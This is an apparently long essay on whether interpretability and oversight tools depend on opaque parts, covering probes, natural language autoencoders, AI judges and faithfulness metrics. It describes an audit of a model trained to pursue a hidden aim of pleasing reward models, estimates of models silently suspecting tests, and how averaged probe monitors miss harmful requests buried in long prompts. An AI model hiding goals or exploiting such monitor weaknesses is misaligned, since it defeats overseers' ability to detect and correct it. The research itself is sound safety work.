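# Can interpretability and oversight methods be understood without relying on other opaque components?

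## What are the parts of an interpretability or oversight method, and when is a part opaque?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the goal of interpretability research as understanding the inner workings of AI systems. Oversight means judging what a model does, such as whether its answer is correct or whether it took an action its instructions forbid. People can do a little of either by hand, but current models are too large and produce too much output for people to do it all, so researchers give much of the work to other AI models. An explanation of one model may then depend on a second model that nobody can explain either.

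### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. It takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The steps are arranged in layers, each working on the output of the one before. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces, and gives a probability for every piece that might come next. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them, over a vast number of examples, to make the output less wrong.

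While the network processes an input, it holds a list of numbers at each layer, called the activation. Activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed, so researchers who want to know how a model handled a particular sentence usually look at activations.

Anyone who has the file can read every weight, but this explains surprisingly little about what the network is doing. Duede (2022) grants in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a deep network is fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense, but argues that the mathematics generally can't be interpreted in terms of whatever the network is about. Part of the reason, which Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, is that weights can combine nonlinearly, so even someone who knows every value can hardly predict how a given input will turn into an output. He adds that many deep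 networks learn high-level representations that don't map neatly onto individual parameters, so the weights may be the wrong place to look. Single neurons (the units that make up a layer) are not much easier to interpret. Anthropic's interpretability researchers report in their Transformer Circuits Thread that networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron.

### The roles in a pipeline

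So researchers study the model through tools. The model under study is the target model, and the pipeline is the chain of steps from that model to the conclusion a person draws about it. An instrument takes a signal out of the target. If the signal is a list of numbers, a describer has to put it into words. A checker scores the result, and a person then draws a conclusion, such as that the model is fit for release. The instrument, describer and checker are themselves made from data, and often from other models, and a fault in that material can become a fault in the part.

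One part can be both instrument and describer. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, is only an instrument. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that these features are labeled by inspection after training, whereas a natural language autoencoder has an English description in place of the dictionary. In a natural language autoencoder, a single model fills both roles. It belongs to a wider family of reader models, language models that take in another model's activations and describe them or answer questions about them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also places activation oracles in this family, which researchers train to answer arbitrary questions about an activation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate the roles in *Faithful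 Activation Verbalization*. Their system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate question-answering model then evaluates that text. A person can inspect the text before the second model evaluates it, but that model is still a neural network.

An audit from May 2026 shows how long the chain can become. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the prediction close to the original activation. Both began as copies of the target model. Training was unstable when it started from plain copies, and the verbalizer in particular produced nonsense, so the team first trained both models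 on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5.

They then tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed would score well with the model that grades answers during training. An auditing agent, itself a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), questioned the target, read the verbalizer's descriptions and wrote a report on what was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the report against a rubric. Two authors had graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and then frozen it for all runs. Because researchers had planted the hidden aim, they knew the right answer independently of any of the tools.

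Three language models (a verbalizer, an agent and a grader) therefore come between the target and the published success rate, and two more (the reconstructor and Opus 4.5) were involved in training the verbalizer. A person can read nearly everything that passes from one model to the next, because it is in English, but can't follow how each model produced its output from its input.

Most pipelines are shorter. The table below lists the parts of four common methods and marks each neural network with "NN". The first method, a linear probe, is a small classifier for one property. It computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. It classifies the property as present when *s* is above a threshold. The last two rows use the reader model and grader from the audit.

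| Method | Instrument | Describer | Checker | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum and a threshold | None: the researcher picks the property beforehand | Labelled examples kept out of training | Labelled examples; a language model (NN) may have supplied the labels |
| Labelled feature | Sparse autoencoder (NN) | Language model (NN) that looks at texts where the feature is strong | Second language model (NN) that scores the label | Activations of the target (NN) on a large body of text |
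| Reader model | Verbalizer (NN) | The same verbalizer (NN) | Reconstructor (NN), then a plain distance between two lists of numbers | Copies of the target (NN); summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 (NN) |
| AI judge | None: the judge (NN) reads text | None needed | Agreement with 22 reports graded by hand | A general language model (NN); a rubric tuned by people |

Only the probe performs its main task without a neural network. Writing about natural language autoencoders in 2026, one commentator called the growing use of such tools "uninterpretable interpretability", though not as an insult. The commentator argued that we should trust a tool less the more complex it is.

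When a method takes several steps to produce a score, the result is also hard to attribute to any one step. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, raises this problem for labelled features, where the effects of writing and scoring a description are hard to separate from whether the feature was interpretable in the first place. A low score might come from an unclear feature, a bad label for a clear feature, or a bad scorer for a good label.

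### What makes a part opaque

The "NN" marks are a rough guide, because "opaque" has several meanings and a part can be opaque in one sense but not another. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three tests of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can start from the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The third test, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure, and is met if someone can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet.

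A linear probe does well on the third test, since such proofs exist for linear models. It does badly on the second, which requires each input to mean something individually, because a single number in an activation usually doesn't. It is borderline on the first. The arithmetic is easy, but there may be thousands of terms, and Lipton says high-dimensional linear models lose simulatability. A very deep decision tree does well on the second test, because every node is readable, but badly on the first, because nobody can hold the whole tree in their head. Even readable parameters can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

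According to Lipton, deep networks fail the training test because nobody can guarantee in advance that the training procedure will work on a new problem. He also remarks that humans pass none of the three tests. That includes the two authors who graded 22 reports by hand, so a human step in a pipeline should not be treated as transparent just because a human performs it.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defines opacity relative to a person. In his account, a process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to them if, given their nature, they could not know all of them. Study or better documentation can remove the first kind of opacity but not the second, at least for that kind of knower.

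Zednik suggests that an element is "epistemically relevant" when the person can cite it to explain some other element or the final output, so what is relevant varies with who is asking. For example, in the audit, a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the target model produced descriptions that mentioned the hidden aim, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that ones trained about two thirds of the way through did not mention reward models at all. Someone who reads the descriptions without knowing the layer is missing a relevant element and can't recover it from the text. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that we should specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose before asking whether a tool is suitable.

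Not everyone accepts Humphreys's definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not come from the limits of the person. If he is right, a more skilled auditor would not remove that opacity.

A system can also be transparent in some ways and opaque in others. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that the computational systems scientists depend on are often ineliminably opaque, and recommends aiming for partial transparency of the right kind. She distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowing how the code implements that algorithm (structural transparency), and knowing what happened on one particular run, with its actual hardware and data (run transparency).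 Any of these can exist without the others. Someone could trace an image through the thousands of neurons in a fairly small network and predict the classification without knowing why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributed. Code written by people can be opaque too. Climate models accumulate local patches that make them work for no principled reason, and eventually the algorithm on paper may no longer be the one that runs. Reading the code also wouldn't reveal what went wrong on a particular run, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope.

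Run transparency matters for reader models because the verbalizer picks each word partly at random, so the same activation can yield different descriptions on different runs. Anyone checking a claim drawn from one description needs to know which description it was and whether descriptions from other runs agreed with it.

Creel also objects to both Humphreys and Lipton that tracing one route from one input to one output is too weak a standard, since a program could meet it if someone traced only the path that immediately produces an error message. Similarly, checking an AI judge's verdicts on a handful of cases and finding them sensible can reasonably increase trust in those verdicts, but it doesn't explain the rest of the judge's behaviour.

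Here, a component is opaque if a competent person cannot understand, step by step, how it turns its input into its output. Being able to repeat the arithmetic is not enough. Language models are opaque by this standard, whatever role they fill. A probe is partly opaque because it applies a simple rule to inputs that are hard to understand.

### Finding a hypothesis and justifying one

How much an opaque part matters depends on what it is used for. Philosophers of science have long separated the context of discovery, where people come up with hypotheses, from the context of justification, where they test them. Duede uses this distinction to argue that opacity is often harmless. His best example comes from knot theory, where mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and its signature, an algebraic property. They trained a network to predict the signature from the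 geometric properties, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured which inputs the predictions were most sensitive to, narrowed the search to three quantities, and formed a conjecture from those. Nobody needs to understand the network to justify the conjecture, because that takes a proof, which doesn't rely on the network's accuracy.

He argues that the situation is different when the output is itself the finding, as when a medical decision rests directly on a network's diagnosis. The reasons for the finding are then inside the network, where nobody can assess them.

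Both uses turn up with natural language autoencoders. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, and this led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for, and find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. The descriptions could have been half invented and the faulty data would still be there for anyone to read. (Whether those data fully explain the behaviour is a separate question.)

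They also used the tool to estimate how often a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. No file can confirm this estimate, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. The researchers varied the conditions, for example by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic, and checked whether the measured suspicion moved in the expected direction. It mostly did, though they caution that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. These checks are useful, but the estimate still depends on the verbalizer's descriptions.

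*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), a reply to Duede, argues that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists use track record, theory and validation to decide which outputs are reliable enough to pursue. For a reliabilist, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, the distinction breaks down. This seems right as a description of how people work, but it doesn't make the knot theorem depend on the network. The more practical worry is that someone can move from discovery to justification without noticing. An auditor may think of the tool as a source of leads, but if she reads a few hundred descriptions, sees nothing alarming and stops looking, she has used it as evidence that there was nothing to find.

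## How do researchers measure whether a component can be understood?

Whether a competent person can follow a component is partly an empirical question, so researchers have tried to measure it. Some test how well people understand the component. Others measure its complexity, for example by counting the rules it contains. Others score how well an explanation matches what the component computes, though an explanation can score well and still be unclear to people.

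In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that the field mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation. An application-grounded test checks whether an explanation helps its intended users do their real task better, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a human-grounded test, people who may have no special training do a simplified task. A functionally-grounded test replaces people with a formal proxy for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree. Proxies are inexpensive to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once somebody has validated them on people. They also want the test to match the claim, so someone who claims that a tool helps doctors should test it on doctors.

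### Tests on people

A common measure in these tests is simulatability. Lipton's version, described earlier, requires a person to work through every calculation. Experimenters usually use a weaker standard and count a model as simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs by any method.

Suppose a person looks at 20 answers and guesses whether an AI judge will pass or fail each one. She gets 12 right. She then studies an explanation of the judge, tries again and gets 17 right. Her accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.85, a gain of 0.25.

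Some of that gain may come from practice. A control group would do both rounds without the explanation. If its members went from 12 to 15 correct answers, practice would account for 0.15 of the 0.25 gain and the explanation for only 0.10. A stricter control would give people a different judge's explanations, so that they had just as much to read. Twenty answers is also a small sample. Even if five answers changed and all five were corrections, that would happen by chance about one time in 32 if each change were equally likely to help or hurt.

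In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a version of this test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census-style records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

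Students were never tested on the examples they had seen explained, because some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which gives away the answer. The forward test cases were also chosen to include equal numbers that the models got right and wrong, so a student who worked out the true answer instead of predicting the model's would score no better than chance.

The 2,166 responses gave little support to most of the five explanation methods. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a small linear model, had the clearest success. It raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval ±8.8) from a baseline of about 71%. A method that compares each case with a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6). The other changes, grouped by type of data or by type of test, ranged from −2.6 to +7.4 points,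 and all their intervals included zero. Each grouping contained ten comparisons, so one success in each would not be very surprising even if no method worked. Practice may also have contributed to the gains, because no group repeated the second round without explanations.

One film review shows how a true explanation can fail to help people predict a model's behavior. The model rated a sentence beginning "A bittersweet film" positive, and one method explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, and the model rated it negative. The explanation no longer applied, so students could not use it to predict the new rating. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

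Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted accuracy. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but improved accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points. It therefore seems unwise to rely only on asking people whether they understand a component.

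Other studies have had similarly mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict the output of a model that answers questions about images, and another in which some text explanations were useful when people had only the explanation to go on. Low scores on the forward test may also partly reflect forgetting, since some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples.

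### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

An overseer has to predict what a component will do and notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well people do both, in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two variables for some participants and eight for others. Some saw the formula ("clear") and others saw only the prediction ("black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

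The clear two-variable model was the easiest to predict. Its formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The researchers then showed people an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high because it adds to the price for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction, although seeing the formula might be expected to make the error easier to spot. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices.

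In the third experiment, people estimated every apartment's price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, but a warning that the apartment's layout was unusual essentially removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible formula gave people so much to look at that they missed the unusual apartment. The participants were laypeople working with one simple model, and a trained auditor might do better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people will notice a readable component's faults, and it suggests that reviewers should judge a case themselves before they look at the component's output.

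Simulatability can also be high when understanding is shallow. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding also knows about the circuit. Both would score 20 out of 20 on a test with ordinary switches, but only the second could work out what happens if a wire comes loose.

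### Counting parts

Tests on people are slow, so many researchers measure a model's size instead. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists tree depth, the number of rules and the number of conditions joined by "and" in those rules. It found that few of the works reviewed took the user's expertise into account, and that none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

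The number of parameters or rules in a component partly reflects how hard it is to understand. Nobody can hold a billion weights in mind, and the two-variable formula was easier to predict than the eight-variable one. But a count doesn't reflect how the component is shown to people. In the first two apartment experiments, the clear eight-variable model was the hardest of the four to predict, harder than the same model shown as a black box. Both versions had the same number of parameters, so showing people all eight weights seems to have made prediction harder.

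Sparsity measures how few terms a component uses at once, such as the number of features a sparse autoencoder needs for one activation. It ignores what the terms mean, so ten familiar medical conditions may be easier to follow than two numbers that correspond to nothing recognizable. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few variables with one that uses few example cases, since a single example can contain far more information than a single variable. They suggest counting "cognitive chunks", the units in which a person thinks, but these depend on the person. For example, a clinician may group several symptoms into one condition, while a layperson considers each symptom separately.

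Description length is the number of bits needed to write a component down in some agreed language. It can be applied to any component, but the length depends on the language, and a short description can be useless to a reader. A few lines of code containing a random-number generator and a starting value can specify a million weights exactly, but would not help anyone understand how the resulting network classifies an image. Researchers have also proposed measuring understanding by the length of a proof about a component's behaviour, which, unlike description length, concerns what the component does.

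### Faithful and plausible explanations

A short, clear explanation can still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. It gives the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision, having learned from example justifications. These justifications will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they match how the model decided. The paper says that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

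The students' ratings mostly measured plausibility. A simulation test also tests faithfulness, because a convincing but false explanation should lead people to wrong predictions, at least if the test includes cases where the falsehood matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. A method that gives the same explanation after someone randomises the model's weights explains nothing about the model. The paper also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a check should give a score and not just a pass or fail.

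Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, published such a score in September 2026. If an explanation really describes how a model uses its input variables, they reason, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into one curve per variable, giving the effect of each value of that variable, and add the curves up:

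*g*(*x*) = *a* + *c*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂) + … + *c*ₚ(*x*ₚ),

where *c*ⱼ is the curve for variable *j* and *a* is a constant that sets the overall level. Apart from this constant they fit nothing, since a flexible learner might find patterns that the explanation did not contain. The score is *R*², which measures how closely *g* reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

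Researchers compared four explanation methods, SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, on 13 real datasets. SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the individual variables. Partial dependence plots show how the model's average prediction changes as one variable changes, and accumulated local effects builds a similar curve from small local changes. As a check, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong inputs. SHAP's score dropped from 0.80 to −0.42, and the other methods' scores also fell below zero.

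The table shows the intact scores and how well each rebuilt predictor did at the original task, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Match with the black box (*R*²) | Accuracy on the real outcome (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | – | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model, fitted directly to the data | – | 0.900 |
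| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted directly to the data | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

The additive spline model is directly readable because it has one smooth curve per variable, and a person can plot them all. It was 0.017 less accurate than the black box. Selbæk and Hammer think their results lean against the view, which they attribute to Cynthia Rudin, that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models. Their reason is that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the readable model would have shown. For oversight, I'd emphasize that the black box's extra accuracy comes from the part of it that these explanations leave out. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions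 between variables, which no sum of separate curves can convey.

The spline model's readability also has limits. One of the datasets has 57 variables, and nobody tested whether people could follow that many curves.

The study also found a fault in LIME, a standard tool. When LIME's reference implementation explains a model that predicts a number, it stores two copies of its weights, one with the signs reversed for display. Selbæk and Hammer found that the obvious way to read the weights gets the signs backwards, so a variable that raises the prediction appears to lower it, and that predictors rebuilt from these weights did worse than a constant guess. They caught the fault during development and added a test that runs LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one variable and checks that the variable's weight is positive. LIME's local model is just a weighted sum, which is about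 as readable as a component gets, but a reader could still have concluded the opposite of the truth because a reversed weight looks as plausible as a correct one.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the scores themselves. They damaged explanations with noise or shuffling and recorded how often each score ranked the intact version higher. Their own score did so 96.7% of the time and an established measure called faithfulness correlation 98.0%, a difference too small to separate the two. Measures of sparseness and complexity did so only 34.6% and 32.4% of the time, so they usually ranked the damaged explanation higher. Noise tends to inflate the effect of a few variables, which makes an explanation look more concentrated and therefore simpler. The test may favour Selbæk and Hammer's score, since the damage was to curves and their score is built from curves, but a measure that ranks a damaged explanation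 above an intact one is still flawed.

They acknowledge that their score measures how informative an explanation is, not whether anyone can understand it. An explanation that spread its content over forty variables could score well but be useless to a person.

### When a language model replaces the person

Researchers have tried replacing human subjects with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithmic agents to make the predictions that people make in user studies, then compared the agents with human results, including Hase and Bansal's. The agents were meant to do relatively well with explanations that help people and relatively badly with ones that don't. Agents that do so can help researchers decide which explanations to test on people.

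A language model could also take the 20-item test, thousands of times and with any controls the researchers want, but its results would mean something different from the students' results. The model can reread all the examples in its prompt, so forgetting would be much less of a problem than it was for the students. If the model is a copy of the AI judge, it might predict 17 of the 20 verdicts without an explanation, so an explanation that would help a person would appear to add little. The model could also use a pattern that no person would notice, such as longer explanations tending to accompany failing verdicts.

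Selbæk and Hammer raise a related objection to scoring explanations by how much they help a trained "student" model. A stronger student gets more out of the same explanation, so the score also depends on the student. When the test subject is a language model, a gain of 0.25 shows that this model can use the explanation, but the measurement then relies on another opaque component. To learn whether people can use the explanation, researchers would need to test some people on the same items.

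### Why scores for parts do not add up

Separate scores for each component aren't enough to calculate how often a person can predict all of them correctly in the same case. Suppose a person could predict the verbalizer, the auditing agent and the grader from the audit described earlier 90% of the time each. If her mistakes were independent, she would predict all three correctly in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of cases. If they weren't, the figure could be anywhere from 70%, if no two mistakes fell on the same case, to 90%, if she always got all three wrong together.

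Even this assumes that each part receives the kind of input it received in its test. A person might predict the grader well on clear reports but badly on the confused ones that an agent writes after reading misleading descriptions. The scores also come in different units, and there is no sensible way to add a gain of 0.25, a count of seven rules and an *R*² of 0.8. Even with a common unit, an average would be misleading, because a clear grading rubric does not make the verbalizer's descriptions faithful. How the parts are put together also matters. For automated labelling, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores.

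Application-grounded evaluation comes closest to scoring a whole pipeline. The audit with a planted aim was a test of this general kind, since it measured how often the full pipeline reached the right answer. But this measures reliability, and a pipeline can be reliable even if nobody can follow it. A simulation test could in principle cover the whole pipeline by asking people to predict the final verdict from the target model's behaviour, before and after they are given an explanation of the pipeline. The experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues each tested people on a single model.

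## Do simple tools such as probes and attribution scores avoid opaque parts?

If opaque components make a pipeline hard to check, one remedy is to use simpler ones. Several popular tools add no neural network. A linear probe is a weighted sum, a gradient score is computed with ordinary calculus, and the logit lens reuses one matrix from the target model. The difficulties are mostly with the inputs to these calculations and the conclusions people draw from the results.

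### A linear probe by hand

Researchers usually turn a probe's weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

For example, an activation with only three numbers might be *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe might have *w* = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and *b* = −1. Multiplying each entry of *w* by the matching entry of *h* gives 2.4, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to 1.7. Adding *b* gives 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe classifies the property as present.

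Anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat these steps, even for a full-sized activation, and see that the first number contributed most to the verdict. The steps don't explain why that number should count in favour of the property, because nobody chose the 1.2. A training procedure adjusted *w* and *b* until *p* was close to 1 on examples labelled as having the property and close to 0 on the rest. The weights therefore reflect some difference between the two groups of examples. If the examples in one group are also longer, or share a particular word, the weights may partly reflect that instead.

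### Who wrote the labels

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a language model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The language model GPT-4o invented the situations, wrote the training messages and rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded messages that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 or reported low confidence in rating. They used the same procedure to label the test data, which came mostly from existing collections of real text.

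This brings an opaque component back in, because GPT-4o's labels defined "high-stakes" and *w* summarizes those labels. The test can't reveal a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the test labels contain the same mistake. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may just reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation. They labelled some of the data by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o's labels, sometimes more than between two human annotators. That is good evidence for the labels, and it doesn't require anyone to understand GPT-4o, but it covers only the messages that remained after those GPT-4o labelled ambiguous were removed.

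The training data also contained misleading words. The researchers removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial", but some misleading words remained. Their best probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when they deleted "emergency".

### Reading a property or learning it

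A probe might identify verbs correctly because the activations mark verbs, or because it has memorised which words tend to be verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always have tag 17. These tags have no connection to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

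| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good when judged only on real tags, but the large one could have reached nearly the same score by memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the simple linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right. Selectivity can also change the answer to a research question. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), so it isn't obvious which layer represents parts of speech better.

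The control can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random tags. Activations carry information about which word the model is reading, and in this control the word determines the tag.

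*Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids much of this problem with a control that moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so that no label is tied to a word. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is chance, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Memorising is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. But the target model may encode a property without using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a simple probe was applied to the activations of a language model with random weights as it processed 300 sentences from film reviews. The probe predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance, although the model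 had never learned anything about sentiment. Presumably the activations preserved some information about the words in the input, and the probe learned to predict sentiment from it. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the target model before drawing conclusions about the trained one.

### Error rates when probes act as monitors

A monitor doesn't need to show how the target works if it catches the right cases. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, a far larger share than real traffic would usually contain. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. The researchers therefore suggest using probes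 as a first filter rather than alone.

That probe was already more complicated than a plain linear one. A model produces an activation for every token (piece of text), and the probe has to combine them into one score, most simply by averaging. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that averaging fails badly on long inputs. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and trained most of their probes only on short prompts because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. Some of the long test prompts contained a harmful request along with a huge amount of ordinary code.

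| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

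The averaged probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average taken over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using the maximum of a running average instead fixes this and is just as easy to understand. But a single misleading passage can then trigger an alarm, and this version flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The probe the team selected passes each activation through a small neural network, takes averages with learned weights over ten-token windows, and keeps the highest average. It is far smaller than a language model, but a person can no longer explain its output by reading one list of weights. The team got an even lower error rate, although with wide error bars, by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain.

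A probe can also get worse when the model it reads is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates to a target model can shift the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold even when the probe's AUC, its ranking score, barely moves. Inspecting *w* would not reveal this shift, because the update leaves *w* unchanged. Resetting the threshold on known harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without anyone having to work out what had changed inside the model.

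### Attribution, local surrogates and the logit lens

Attribution methods score each part of an input by its effect on the output. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. For a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂). For a neural network, the gradient depends on the input, and a computer calculates it by working backwards through the layers. Nobody could do this by hand for a large model, but the definition is exact and the method adds no trained component.

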